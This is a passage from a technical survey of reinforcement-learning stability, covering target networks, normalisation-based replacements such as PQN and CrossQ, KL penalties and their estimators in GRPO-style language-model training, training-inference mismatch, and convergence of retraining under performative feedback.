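| η | Factor per copying round | Weight at the fixed point (correct weight: 1) |
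|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.188 | 1, but learning moves away from it |
| 1 | 0.990 | −15.7 |
| 2 | 0.849 | −0.89 |
| 10 | 0.396 | −0.10 |

Every penalty strong enough to stabilise this example gives both estimates the wrong sign, and leaving w at zero would have been more accurate. Che and colleagues cite earlier work by Manek and Kolter that found the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the weights converge to the penalised solution. The proof assumes linear features, data in which every state-action pair keeps appearing, and decaying step sizes, with the target network moving ever more slowly relative to the main one. It also uses two projections. One keeps the target weights inside a large ball, and the other limits the main weights before they are averaged into the target weights, so that no single update can move the target network far. The balls are usually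 so large that the projections have no effect in practice.

They bound its error by a multiple of two terms, one proportional to η and the other the error of the best fit the features allow. This bound is useful because the unpenalised solution can be arbitrarily bad when the data come from a very different policy. But the theorem requires the features to be small relative to √η. Scaling the features down meets this requirement, as they note, but dividing the features by 10 has the same effect as multiplying η by 100.

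The paper extends the method to Q-learning, including cases where the policy that collects the data changes. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022), in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, object that this version in effect solves a different problem, with a much smaller discount factor. For example, when the values are stored in a table with a separate penalty on each entry, the regression sets the entry to (r + γv̄)/(1 + η), where v̄ is the frozen value of the next state. With η = 0.1, this divides the rewards by 1.1 and reduces a discount factor of 0.99 to 0.9, so a learner that should look about a hundred steps ahead looks only about ten steps ahead.

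### Capping the targets

Chen, Clarke and Maguluri keep the original discount factor γ and cap the target network's values instead. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so their algorithm caps those values at plus or minus that limit before using them in a target. They describe it as the first version of Q-learning with linear approximation that is provably stable without strong assumptions. It needs a data-collecting policy that tries every action in every state and keeps returning to all the states.

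Their error bound has four parts. The first is the starting error, which shrinks by a factor of γ with each copying round. The second and third come from an unfinished regression and from sampling noise, and the designer can make both as small as desired by taking more and smaller steps. The fourth never goes away and equals 1/(1 − γ) times the worst error in fitting a single round of targets with the features.

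In the two-state example with zero rewards, this fourth part is large. The example doesn't meet the requirement of returning to every state, but the arithmetic of capping is the same. At γ = 0.99 the cap is 100. A positive starting weight grows by a factor of 1.188 per round until 2w̄ exceeds 100. Both targets then stay at 99, and the regression settles at w = 59.4. The estimates stop growing, but they settle at 59.4 for state 1 and the cap of 100 for state 2, although both true values are 0.

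This is consistent with the theorem, since capping guarantees bounded estimates but their accuracy depends on the features. The true values lie between 0 and 100 and the capped estimates between −100 and 100, so no estimate can be wrong by more than 200. At this discount factor, the theorem's error bound is therefore uninformative once the features' error in fitting a single round of targets exceeds 2, and here it is almost 40. The proof also requires very small steps, at most about 8 × 10⁻⁷ times a constant that depends on the features.

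### Replacing the copy with normalisation

A target network also delays learning because, with one-step targets, information about a reward moves back only one step each time the value network is copied. Some researchers have therefore tried to do without it. Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* that a target network acts as an implicit and inflexible regulariser. They replaced it with an explicit, more easily tuned penalty on the function that the value network computes, and reported faster learning and better performance.

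The more common substitute is normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Divergence in the two-state example depends on state 2's feature being twice as large as state 1's. If the learner scales both features to 1, both estimates become w and both targets become γw, so each round multiplies the weight by γ, which shrinks it. But the learner can then no longer tell the two states apart. A wide network layer avoids this problem because two states can produce patterns of activity that differ but have the same overall size.

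*Layer normalisation* subtracts the layer's average activity and divides by its standard deviation, separately for each input. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently wide network with layer normalisation and a penalty on the weights converges with off-policy data and no target network. The proof assumes bounded weights and smooth activation functions, and it doesn't specify how wide the network must be.

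The penalty again causes bias. At γ = 0.99, the theorem requires a coefficient of at least (γ/2)², about 0.245, on the final layer in the simplest case. A single state with a feature of 1 and a reward of 1 at every step has a true value of 100, but with that penalty the estimate settles at 1/(0.01 + 0.245), or just under 4. Gallici and colleagues recommend using the penalty sparingly. They needed only a small penalty on Baird's star, and layer normalisation alone was enough in all their other tests, so most of the experiments succeeded under conditions the proof does not cover.

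Their algorithm, the parallelised Q-network (PQN), has no target network and no large store of past experience. It runs many copies of the environment at once and learns from the data as they arrive. On a sample of ten Atari games, it scored higher than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most widely used alternative, and trained in 1 hour compared with PPO's 2.5. It also beat two improved versions of DQN over the same number of frames, using 780,000 gradient updates compared with their 12.5 million. In a longer run on all 57 games, it reached the median score of Rainbow, an elaborate descendant of DQN that needs about three days of training per game. PQN reached human level in 40 games and did worst in those that require a lot of exploration.

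The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In Craftax, an open-ended survival game, PQN with a recurrent network scored 16 per cent of the maximum, compared with 15.3 per cent for PPO. In the hardest scenarios of a multi-agent combat game, PQN learned to coordinate in about 10 minutes, while QMix, an established method, took an hour.

These results don't isolate the effect of normalisation, because PQN also weakens two other parts of the triad. Its data come from the current policy, apart from some random exploration, and its targets blend rewards over several steps, so they depend less on bootstrapping. The blended targets clearly outperformed one-step targets. Fresh data seem to matter less for stability. With a store of a million transitions put back, PQN reached the same final performance but took about six times as long to train.

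CrossQ, a method for continuous actions such as the forces in a robot's joints, uses *batch normalisation*, which takes its averages over a batch of data. The stored actions come from old policies and the next actions come from the current one, so separate averages would treat the estimate and its target differently. *Exploring the robustness of TractOracle methods in RL-based tractography* (2025) describes how CrossQ sends both sets of actions through the same network together so that they share one set of averages.

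*CrossNorm* (Bhatt, Argus and colleagues, 2019) tested an early version of the idea by removing the target network from DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. DDPG then learned none of four simulated walking and running tasks. Adding shared batch normalisation made training stable, and the algorithm beat the original on all four. Layer normalisation also made training stable, but on average it performed worse than DDPG with its target network.

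Later tests partly support this. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) credits CrossQ with state-of-the-art data efficiency on one family of simulated robot tasks but finds it sensitive to tuning on another, the DeepMind Control tasks. Normalising the weights as well made it stable and allowed more updates per sample. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) tried a similar change on a simulated walker. It reports faster early learning but about the same final performance, and calls these single-task results preliminary. Gallici and colleagues found that adding CrossQ's extra steps to PQN made it perform worse on Atari.

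Vasan, Elsayed and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers*, went furthest in removing components. Their algorithm learns from each sample once, as it arrives, and relies on normalising the inputs and internal features and scaling the errors. Adding a target network slowed learning unless the copy followed the main network closely. Three standard algorithms failed badly when they could store only one sample, while the new one learned well enough to control two real robots. It also learns on-policy, so its success is weaker evidence about the full triad.

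Target networks are therefore unnecessary in a fair number of tested tasks, though different algorithms replace them with different kinds of normalisation. Most of the evidence for PQN's speed comes from its own developers, and the 2025 tests concern CrossQ.

### Learning without a value network

Some methods for training language models avoid the problem by having no value network, or *critic*. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each finished answer and compares its score with the group's average. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1, −1, −1 and +1, and training makes the first and last answers more likely.

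GRPO doesn't use a learned estimate of future reward, so it doesn't bootstrap and has no use for a target network. But it has to finish each answer before learning from it, and the basic version gives every word of an answer the same credit. The policy can also still shift the reward function's scores, and comparing answers within a group doesn't prevent this. The original form of GRPO also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from a reference policy.

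## What does a KL penalty to a reference policy do?

A KL penalty to a fixed reference policy changes which policy is optimal, because the objective now balances reward against distance from the reference. A target network doesn't change the solution.

### The best policy under the penalty

Suppose a language model answers a single prompt. The policy gives each possible answer y a probability π(y), the reference policy gives it π_ref(y), and the answer earns a reward r(y). Training maximises

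J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Writing out the KL divergence puts everything under one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The terms in square brackets are like probabilities that don't yet add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), gives a proper distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

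Only the last term depends on π, and its divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

Here is an example with three possible answers and invented numbers:

| Answer | Reward | Reference policy | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 44% | 7% |
| B | 0.5 | 30% | 36% | 27% |
| C | 1 | 10% | 20% | 66% |

At β = 0.25, answer C has a weight of 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46 out of a total Z of 8.28, so its probability is 66 per cent. The average reward is 0.25 under the reference, 0.38 at β = 1 and 0.79 at β = 0.25. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.07 nats at β = 1 and 1.06 nats at β = 0.25.

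Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to answer C. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this *distribution collapse*. They point out that collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the unpenalised objective does not reward variety. Earlier work on translation, summarisation and dialogue had found the same pattern in practice, with less fluent and more repetitive text.

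### The reference as a prior

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the results to sum to 1. The formula for π* has the same form, so Korbak and colleagues treat the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of C against A are 1 to 6. At β = 0.25, the evidence multiplies these odds by e⁴, or about 55, giving posterior odds of about 9 to 1.

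β sets how heavily the evidence counts. Because exp(r/0.25) is exp(r) multiplied by itself four times, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 is like observing the same evidence four times over, errors in the reward included.

On this reading, the goal of training is to find the closest available approximation to the posterior, and other methods can serve the same goal. For example, if the only requirement is that an answer contain no swear words, a program can draw answers from the reference policy and discard any that contain them. Korbak and colleagues argue that penalised training works because it brings the policy close to a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward without the penalty makes the text degenerate, while a method outside reinforcement learning that minimises a different divergence gives comparable results.

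They concede that this view offers little help in choosing β. It also had not explained why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for π* does imply such a relation for small departures from the reference, where the gain in reward is about √(2V × KL) and V is the variance of the reward under the reference. In the example at β = 1, the predicted gain is 0.12 and the actual gain is 0.13. The approximation gets worse further from the reference, so it can't account for a whole training run.

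### Limiting each step or limiting total drift

The reference can be the policy from the previous round of training or a fixed initial policy, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. The penalty has the same form in both cases, but its long-run effect differs.

If each round penalises distance from the previous policy, the solution for round k + 1 is proportional to π_k(y) exp(r(y)/β). After n rounds, the policy is proportional to

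π₀(y) exp(n r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting policy. Four rounds at β = 1 therefore produce exactly the β = 0.25 column of the table. Ten rounds give answer C 98 per cent, and with enough rounds it gets everything, just as it would without a penalty. Here β only determines how many rounds this takes. If every round instead penalises distance from the initial policy, the solution is the same each time, and C stays at 20 per cent however long training continues.

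This argument assumes that the rewards stay fixed and that each round finds the exact solution. With a neural network, a step limit can also affect which imperfect solution training reaches, but it doesn't change which policy would be best.

Step limits are useful because the data come from the previous policy and are a poor guide to policies far from it. Mirror descent, a general optimisation method, gives the round-by-round formula above when it measures distance by KL divergence. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) caps the KL divergence of each update. PPO uses a rule called clipping, which needs less computation. Under this rule, changing an action's probability stops improving the training objective once the probability has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20 per cent. If a good answer had a probability of 10 per cent when the policy produced it, raising that to 12 per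 cent improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. Clipping is not a strict cap, because updates for other answers can still push the probability past 12 per cent.

Training for language models often combines a step limit with a limit on total drift. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model on people's choices among four continuations of a text. They then used PPO to train the language model GPT-2 on the reward

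r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

with the initial model as the reference. They wanted the penalty to preserve variety and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. It also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they had asked people to judge only its style. GRPO has the same two parts, clipping against the previous policy and a KL penalty to the reference. Zhang and colleagues update the reference periodically, which makes a drift limit behave more like a step limit.

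Ziegler and colleagues also tested how close training comes to π*. They used a known reward, a classifier's score for positive sentiment. To estimate π*, they drew many continuations from the initial model and weighted each by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, the policy still earned clearly less than the best possible reward at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

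### Estimating the divergence from samples

A language model can produce too many answers for anyone to sum over, so training estimates the KL divergence from sampled answers. The model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Its log ratio is therefore a sum over tokens:

ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) = Σ ln( π(yₜ | earlier text) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier text) ).

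A token with a probability of 0.5 under the policy and 0.25 under the reference adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

Three estimators are common. With δ = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled answer or token, they are

k₁ = −ln δ,  k₂ = ½ (ln δ)²,  k₃ = δ − 1 − ln δ.

The bent coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time shows how they behave when the reference is a fair coin:

| Outcome | Probability | k₁ | k₂ | k₃ |
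|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.9 | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| Tails | 0.1 | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average | | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |

The true divergence is 0.368 nats, so k₁ and k₃ are right on average and k₂ is too low. Unlike k₃, k₁ can be negative for individual samples. Many researchers prefer k₃ because it varies less from sample to sample, but it does so reliably only when the two policies are close. For this coin, k₃ has a slightly larger standard deviation than k₁. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that k₃'s variance can be infinite when the policies differ greatly.

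### Putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss

An accurate estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a correct gradient. Changing the network's weights changes both how often each answer appears and the value of the estimate k for that answer, so the gradient has two parts:

∇E[k] = E[k ∇ln π] + E[∇k],

where E is the average over sampled answers. Programmers can subtract βk from the reward, where the training software treats it as a plain number, and this keeps only the first part. They can also add βk to the loss, the quantity that the software minimises by differentiating it. This keeps only the second part, because the software does not differentiate through the sampling.

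Each option multiplies ∇ln π by one number for heads and another for tails. Adding the same constant to both numbers has no effect on average, so their difference determines how the penalty moves the coin. A positive difference pulls it back towards fair.

| Estimator and place | Multiplier of ∇ln π | Heads minus tails |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ in the reward | −ln δ | 2.20 |
| k₂ in the loss | −ln δ | 2.20 |
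| k₁ in the loss | 1 | 0 |
| k₃ in the loss | 1 − δ | 4.44 |
| k₃ in the reward | δ − 1 − ln δ | −2.25 |

The correct multiplier is −ln δ. Liu and colleagues prove that k₁ in the reward and k₂ in the loss both produce it when the samples come from the current policy, even though k₂ is a biased estimate of the KL divergence. With k₁ in the loss, the reference drops out of the gradient and only noise remains. With k₃ in the reward, the penalty pushes this coin further from fair because it penalises tails more, and the policy already chooses tails too rarely. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) traces such errors to open-source releases that differentiate a KL estimate as a loss, as if this gave the gradient of the KL divergence.

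GRPO puts k₃ in the loss. The resulting multiplier is close to the correct one near δ = 1, but the error is lopsided further away. If the policy makes an answer 100 times more likely than the reference does, GRPO's multiplier is 0.99 instead of 4.6. If the policy makes it 100 times less likely, GRPO's multiplier is −99 instead of −4.6.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Comedy of Estimators* that using k₃ in the loss follows the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), token by token. If each of the three answers is a single token and β = 0.25, the best policy then gives A 14.5 per cent, B 14.0 per cent and C 71.5 per cent, instead of the 7, 27 and 66 per cent given by the formula for π*.

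Shah and colleagues tested four of these options by training two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 maths problems. They used values of β from 0.05 to 1 and made one update per batch so that the samples matched the policy.

- With k₃ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β for both models.
- With k₁ in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, and Qwen at some values, including β = 1. When the researchers made four updates per batch, Qwen collapsed at every β.
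- With k₁ in the reward or k₃ in the loss, training was stable.

Of the two stable options, k₁ in the reward generally scored higher than k₃ in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen solved 64.0 per cent of 500 maths problems with k₁ in the reward and 61.3 per cent with k₃ in the loss. On college biology questions, which were not part of the training, it scored 64.7 and 52.5 per cent respectively. Llama showed a larger difference in maths (48.1 against 41.9 per cent) but almost none in biology.

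Training was stable with k₃ in both the reward and the loss, a combination that supplies both parts of the gradient. In a shorter comparison at β = 0.1, Qwen scored 59 per cent on biology with this combination and 44 per cent with k₃ in the loss alone.

A large penalty limited improvement even with the correct gradient. With k₁ in the reward, Qwen's maths score fell from 64.0 per cent at β = 0.05 to 38.3 per cent at β = 1. The untrained model scored 26.3 per cent with the same prompt format, so the stronger penalty prevented most of the improvement.

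The two research groups disagree about how harmful k₁ in the loss is. Liu and colleagues tried it on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with β = 0.5, and the run was almost indistinguishable from one with no penalty. In theory, k₁ in the loss adds only noise, and whether that noise ruins a run may depend on the model and the settings. In the same set-up, k₂ in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference and the rewards steadier than k₃ did.

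### Adjusting β towards a target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e).

If the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 6.6, then e is 0.1 and β rises by 1 per cent. At 12 nats, e would be 1, but it is capped at 0.2, so β rises by 2 per cent. At that rate β takes 35 adjustments to double, so a brief jump in the estimated divergence has little effect on β.

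"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" set KL targets of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. Each continuation was 24 tokens long, so the targets average about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. For summarisation, the paper used a fixed penalty coefficient β of 0.1 or 0.03, depending on the dataset.

If the controller settles and training finds the best policy for the final β, the result is the policy with the highest reward at the target divergence. In the three-answer example, a target of 1.06 nats leads to β = 0.25. The largest possible divergence there is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, reached by always giving answer C, so with a higher target the controller would keep lowering β indefinitely.

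### When on-policy samples become off-policy

These gradients are correct only if the samples come from the policy being trained. PPO and GRPO often make several updates on one batch, so the later updates use samples from an older policy. Many large systems also generate text and train at the same time to avoid idle time, so the samples come from an even older policy.

Without a value network, stale samples can't trigger the deadly triad, but they still bias the gradient. If an answer had a probability of 0.2 when the policy produced it and has a probability of 0.1 now, it appears twice as often in the data as it would under the current policy. *Importance sampling* corrects this by multiplying the answer's contribution by the ratio of the new probability to the old, which is 0.5 here. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO omits this ratio from its KL term, so with stale samples the gradient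 generally differs from that of the intended objective.

A KL penalty can stabilise training on stale samples even when its gradient is inexact. Shah and colleagues trained two Qwen models, one on maths and one on an arithmetic game, using samples from much older versions of the policy. Training was unstable without a penalty. At β = 0.005, it was stable with either k₁ in the reward or k₃ in the loss, although neither gives an exact gradient for stale samples.

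Samples can be off-policy even when the weights are up to date. Most systems generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two programs do the same calculation in a different order, and because computers round at each step, their probabilities differ slightly. This *training-inference mismatch* is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a rounding difference can change which subnetworks are chosen.

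*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the damage by comparing a standard text generator with one that reproduces the training program's probabilities exactly. Both runs trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on maths problems with a single update per batch, which ruled out stale weights as a cause. With the standard generator, the training reward reached 0.574 but began to fall after step 280 and dropped to 0.255, while the score on problems from a 2024 maths competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matched generator, the training reward rose to 0.753 and the competition score to 0.534. The generator was the only difference between the runs, so the mismatch was enough to cause the collapse.

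Tracking the KL divergence between successive policies may give no warning that the reward is falling. In a GRPO run with a smaller model, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps while the KL estimates stayed almost flat. The training program had recomputed the old policy's probabilities itself, so the estimates compared two of its own calculations and did not include the difference between its probabilities and the generator's.

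A few tokens can cause most of the harm. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes sequences in which one token had a probability above 0.4 in the generator and as little as 0.01 in the training program, while the probabilities of the other tokens differed by only about 0.001. The correct importance weight for such a token is 0.01/0.4, or one fortieth, but without correction the token gets a weight of 1.

When the training program gives a token a much higher probability than the generator did, the weight becomes very large. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated from data on a mixture-of-experts model that exact weights removed the bias but made their bound on the gradient's error more than twenty times larger. The usual compromise is to cap the weights, which brings back some bias. Yu, Zhao and colleagues propose a cap of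 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the token's probability in the training program and λ is a setting, so the cap is tighter for more probable tokens. This method had the highest average score of those they compared, on three models and five maths benchmarks.

Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists three: recording the generator's choice of subnetworks and reusing it in training, matching the low-level code of the two programs, and using a more precise number format in both. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the mismatch changes during training and proposes adjusting the learning rate. The LongCat-Next team first tried other fixes, which delayed the breakdown by only a few steps, and then filtered out the affected samples.

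## When does retraining settle if the environment responds to the policy?

The formula for the best penalised policy takes the reward function as given, but under reflexive feedback the next deployment changes it. Repeated retraining means deploying a policy, observing the reward function it induces, optimising against that function, and deploying the result. Whether this process settles depends on how sharply the environment responds to a change in policy, and on how much the penalty limits the policy's response.

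### Stable policies and optimal policies

Mandal and colleagues named the study of this loop *performative reinforcement learning*. Write V(π′ | π) for the total discounted reward that π′ would earn in the environment that π brings about. A policy π is *performatively stable* if

V(π | π) ≥ V(π′ | π) for every policy π′,

and *performatively optimal* if

V(π | π) ≥ V(π′ | π′) for every policy π′.

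Under the first definition, every alternative is evaluated in the environment that π has produced, while under the second, each is evaluated in the environment it would produce. A stable policy is a fixed point of retraining, but it is not necessarily good.

Mandal and colleagues show the difference with one state and two actions. If the policy plays a with probability θ, action a pays 1/2 − εθ and action b pays 1/2 + εθ, where ε is a positive number below 1/4. Whenever θ is above zero, b pays more, so retraining moves to always playing b. Both actions then pay 1/2 and no other policy does better, so always playing b is stable. But a policy that plays a a quarter of the time earns

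¼(½ − ε/4) + ¾(½ + ε/4) = ½ + ε/8

per step, which is the most any policy can earn. With ε = 0.2 that is 0.525 instead of 0.5. Playing a raises the reward for b, and the policy collects the higher reward on the other three quarters of its choices. Anyone who retrained from this optimum would see b paying 0.55 and a paying 0.45, drop a, and end up back at 0.5.

The derivative of the average reward with respect to θ shows what retraining leaves out. It has two parts:

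(r_a − r_b) + [θ r_a′ + (1 − θ) r_b′] = −2εθ + ε(1 − 2θ).

The first part is the effect of choosing *a* more often while the rewards stay fixed at their current values, and the second is the effect of the rewards changing. Retraining uses only the first part, which reaches zero at θ = 0. The sum of the two parts reaches zero at θ = 1/4.

### Two actions and a fixed reference

A KL penalty weakens the policy's reaction to the rewards it observes. Suppose a policy plays action A with probability θ and action B otherwise, and the reference policy is uniform. The formula for the best penalised policy then makes the next log-odds of A equal to the reward gap divided by β:

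ln( θ_next / (1 − θ_next) ) = (r_A − r_B) / β.

Suppose first that use lowers an action's reward, as when readers tire of whatever they see most. Let the gap be k(1 − 2θ), where k measures how strongly the rewards respond. At θ = 1/2 the actions pay the same and retraining changes nothing. Near that point, each round multiplies the distance from 1/2 by −k/(2β). Retraining therefore settles when β exceeds k/2, and in this example it does so from any start. With a weaker penalty it overshoots. At k/β = 4, a policy that starts one percentage point from the fixed point goes

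0.51 → 0.48 → 0.54 → 0.42 → 0.65 → 0.23 → 0.90 → 0.04 → 0.98 → 0.02 → …

and from then on alternates between about 0.02 and 0.98.

If use raises an action's reward instead, as when people come to like what they know, the gap is k(2θ − 1). The multiplier is +k/(2β), so the threshold is the same, but above it the policy moves toward whichever action it initially favoured. At k/β = 4, a policy that starts at θ = 0.51 climbs to about 0.98 and stays there, while one that starts at 0.49 falls to about 0.02.

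To compare earnings, let k = 1 and let the two rewards average 1/2, so that each lies between 0 and 1.

| KL weight | Use lowers the reward | Use raises the reward |
|---|---|---|
| β above 0.5 | settles at θ = 0.5, earning 0.5 per step | settles at θ = 0.5, earning 0.5 per step |
| β = 0.25 | alternates between 0.02 and 0.98, earning 0.04 | locks in at 0.02 or 0.98, earning 0.96 |

In the alternating case, every retraining looks like a large improvement. The new policy would earn 0.96 per step under the rewards just observed, but it earns 0.04 once the environment has responded. Evaluating a policy only on logged rewards would not reveal the drop.

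In the self-reinforcing case, the penalty that guarantees convergence leads to an even split, which earns 0.5, less than any other policy. Whether lock-in is harmful depends on what the reward measures, so we can't tell just from seeing that retraining has settled.

The uniform reference also makes the first case look easier than it is, because that reference is the best policy. Suppose instead that the reference plays A 90 per cent of the time. With β = 1, retraining settles on a policy that plays A about 82 per cent of the time and earns 0.29 per step, when 0.5 is possible. Weaker penalties bring the policy closer to an even split, but by β = 0.25 it alternates again. These results assume a fixed reference. Resetting it to a recent policy changes the outcome, as a later section shows.

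### What the convergence theorem requires

For problems with many states, Mandal and colleagues prove convergence under a *sensitivity* assumption. They describe a policy by its *occupancy* d, where d(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s. The entries of d add up to 1/(1 − γ). The assumption is that for any two occupancies d and d′,

‖r_d − r_d′‖ ≤ ε_r ‖d − d′‖ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖ ≤ ε_p ‖d − d′‖,

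where r and P are the rewards and transition probabilities that each occupancy induces, and ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. Small changes in behaviour may cause only proportionally small changes in the environment.

Each round then maximises the total reward minus (λ/2)‖d‖², a penalty on the squared occupancy. Their first theorem says that with S states, repeated retraining converges to the stable policy of this penalised problem if

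λ > 12 S^{3/2} (2ε_r + 5S ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

The distance to the stable point shrinks geometrically. If λ is twice this minimum and γ = 0.9, about 31 rounds are enough to reduce the distance to 0.01.

But the minimum penalty strength λ is very large, about 76,000 for a problem with 10 states, γ = 0.9, a reward sensitivity of 0.01 and transitions that do not respond to the policy at all. The penalised optimum is the feasible occupancy closest to r/λ. If each state has two actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, setting every reward to zero would move that optimum by less than 0.0001, in a vector whose entries add up to 10. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence, but to a policy that barely depends on the rewards it is meant to maximise.

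Most of that figure comes from the method of proof. If the transitions are fixed, so is the set of feasible occupancies, and replacing two points with their nearest points in a fixed convex set never moves them further apart. Two occupancies a distance x apart therefore lead to next occupancies at most ε_r x/λ apart, so retraining is a contraction when λ exceeds ε_r, which is 0.01 in this example. The theorem needs a longer proof because it also allows the transitions, and therefore the set of feasible occupancies, to change. Mandal and colleagues work through the dual problem, which has one variable per state and a fixed feasible set, and each step of that argument introduces a factor of S or 1/(1 − γ).

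The simpler condition matches an older result about supervised learning. In *performative prediction*, a deployed model changes the data its successor trains on, as when a bank's credit model leads applicants to change what they report. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the standard theorem that retraining converges if the sensitivity of the data to the model is smaller than the loss function's strong convexity divided by its smoothness. Strong convexity measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and smoothness limits how fast its gradient can change. The theorem guarantees nothing if any of its assumptions fails. With fixed transitions, the occupancy penalty has strong convexity λ and smoothness 1, so the theorem's condition is again λ > ε_r.

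A penalty on squared occupancy is not a KL penalty. It has no reference policy, and it favours visiting all states and actions equally often. An entropy bonus comes closer. The entropy of a policy over n actions is H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), and

KL(π ‖ uniform) = ln n − H(π),

so rewarding entropy with weight β gives the same optimum as a KL penalty to a uniform reference. A KL penalty to any other reference that gives every action some chance is an entropy bonus plus an adjustment of β ln π_ref(a) to each reward. Mandal and colleagues say their results extend easily to any strongly convex penalty on occupancy, and *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* proves that the entropy term is one. The figure of 76,000 is nevertheless specific to the squared penalty and should not be read as a value for β.

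The penalty also moves the fixed point. Mandal and colleagues bound how far the resulting policy falls short of being stable for the original rewards, and how far its return falls below that of the performatively optimal policy. Both gaps vanish as the environment's response goes to zero. However, the first bound grows like 1/(1 − γ)⁶. In the ten-state example, it is about 316,000 times an unstated constant, although no policy's return can exceed 10. Mandal and colleagues believe a more careful analysis could improve both bounds.

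### Retraining against simulated followers

In experiments by Mandal and colleagues, retraining converges at much smaller penalties. A principal and a group of followers share control of a figure that has to cross a grid to a goal. The principal proposes each move, and the followers can override it by majority vote. An ordinary step lowers the reward by 0.01, and a step onto one of the worst squares lowers it by 0.5. A follower loses 0.05 each time it intervenes. Only the principal retrains. The followers respond to its latest policy using a fixed formula, in which the probability of a response rises exponentially with its value. A sharpness setting controls how strongly they favour more valuable responses.

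With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, retraining settled when the followers responded smoothly but failed when their sharpness was 200. If two responses differ in value by 0.05, followers with a sharpness of 10 favour the better one by odds of about 1.6 to 1, while those with a sharpness of 200 favour it by about 22,000 to 1. At the higher sharpness, a slight change in the principal's policy switches the environment almost completely, much as in the two-action loop when k is large relative to β. With sharpness held at 10, retraining converged only when λ was large enough, and it converged faster as λ increased.

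The principal can also take one gradient step per round instead of optimising fully. This converged when the step size was at most about 1/λ and diverged when it was much larger. In a further test, the principal estimated the environment from sampled journeys, and the policy settled into a region around the stable point that shrank as the number of samples increased. The theory for this case also requires overlap, which means that the deployed policy must already take, reasonably often, the actions that the next policy will favour, because otherwise its data contain no information about those actions.

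These runs show that retraining can settle with a penalty well below the theorem's minimum. But they come from one small simulated world where followers respond by a smooth formula, so they don't indicate how large a penalty a real audience would require. The next section covers followers who learn for themselves, who are harder to deal with.

### When there is no stable policy to find

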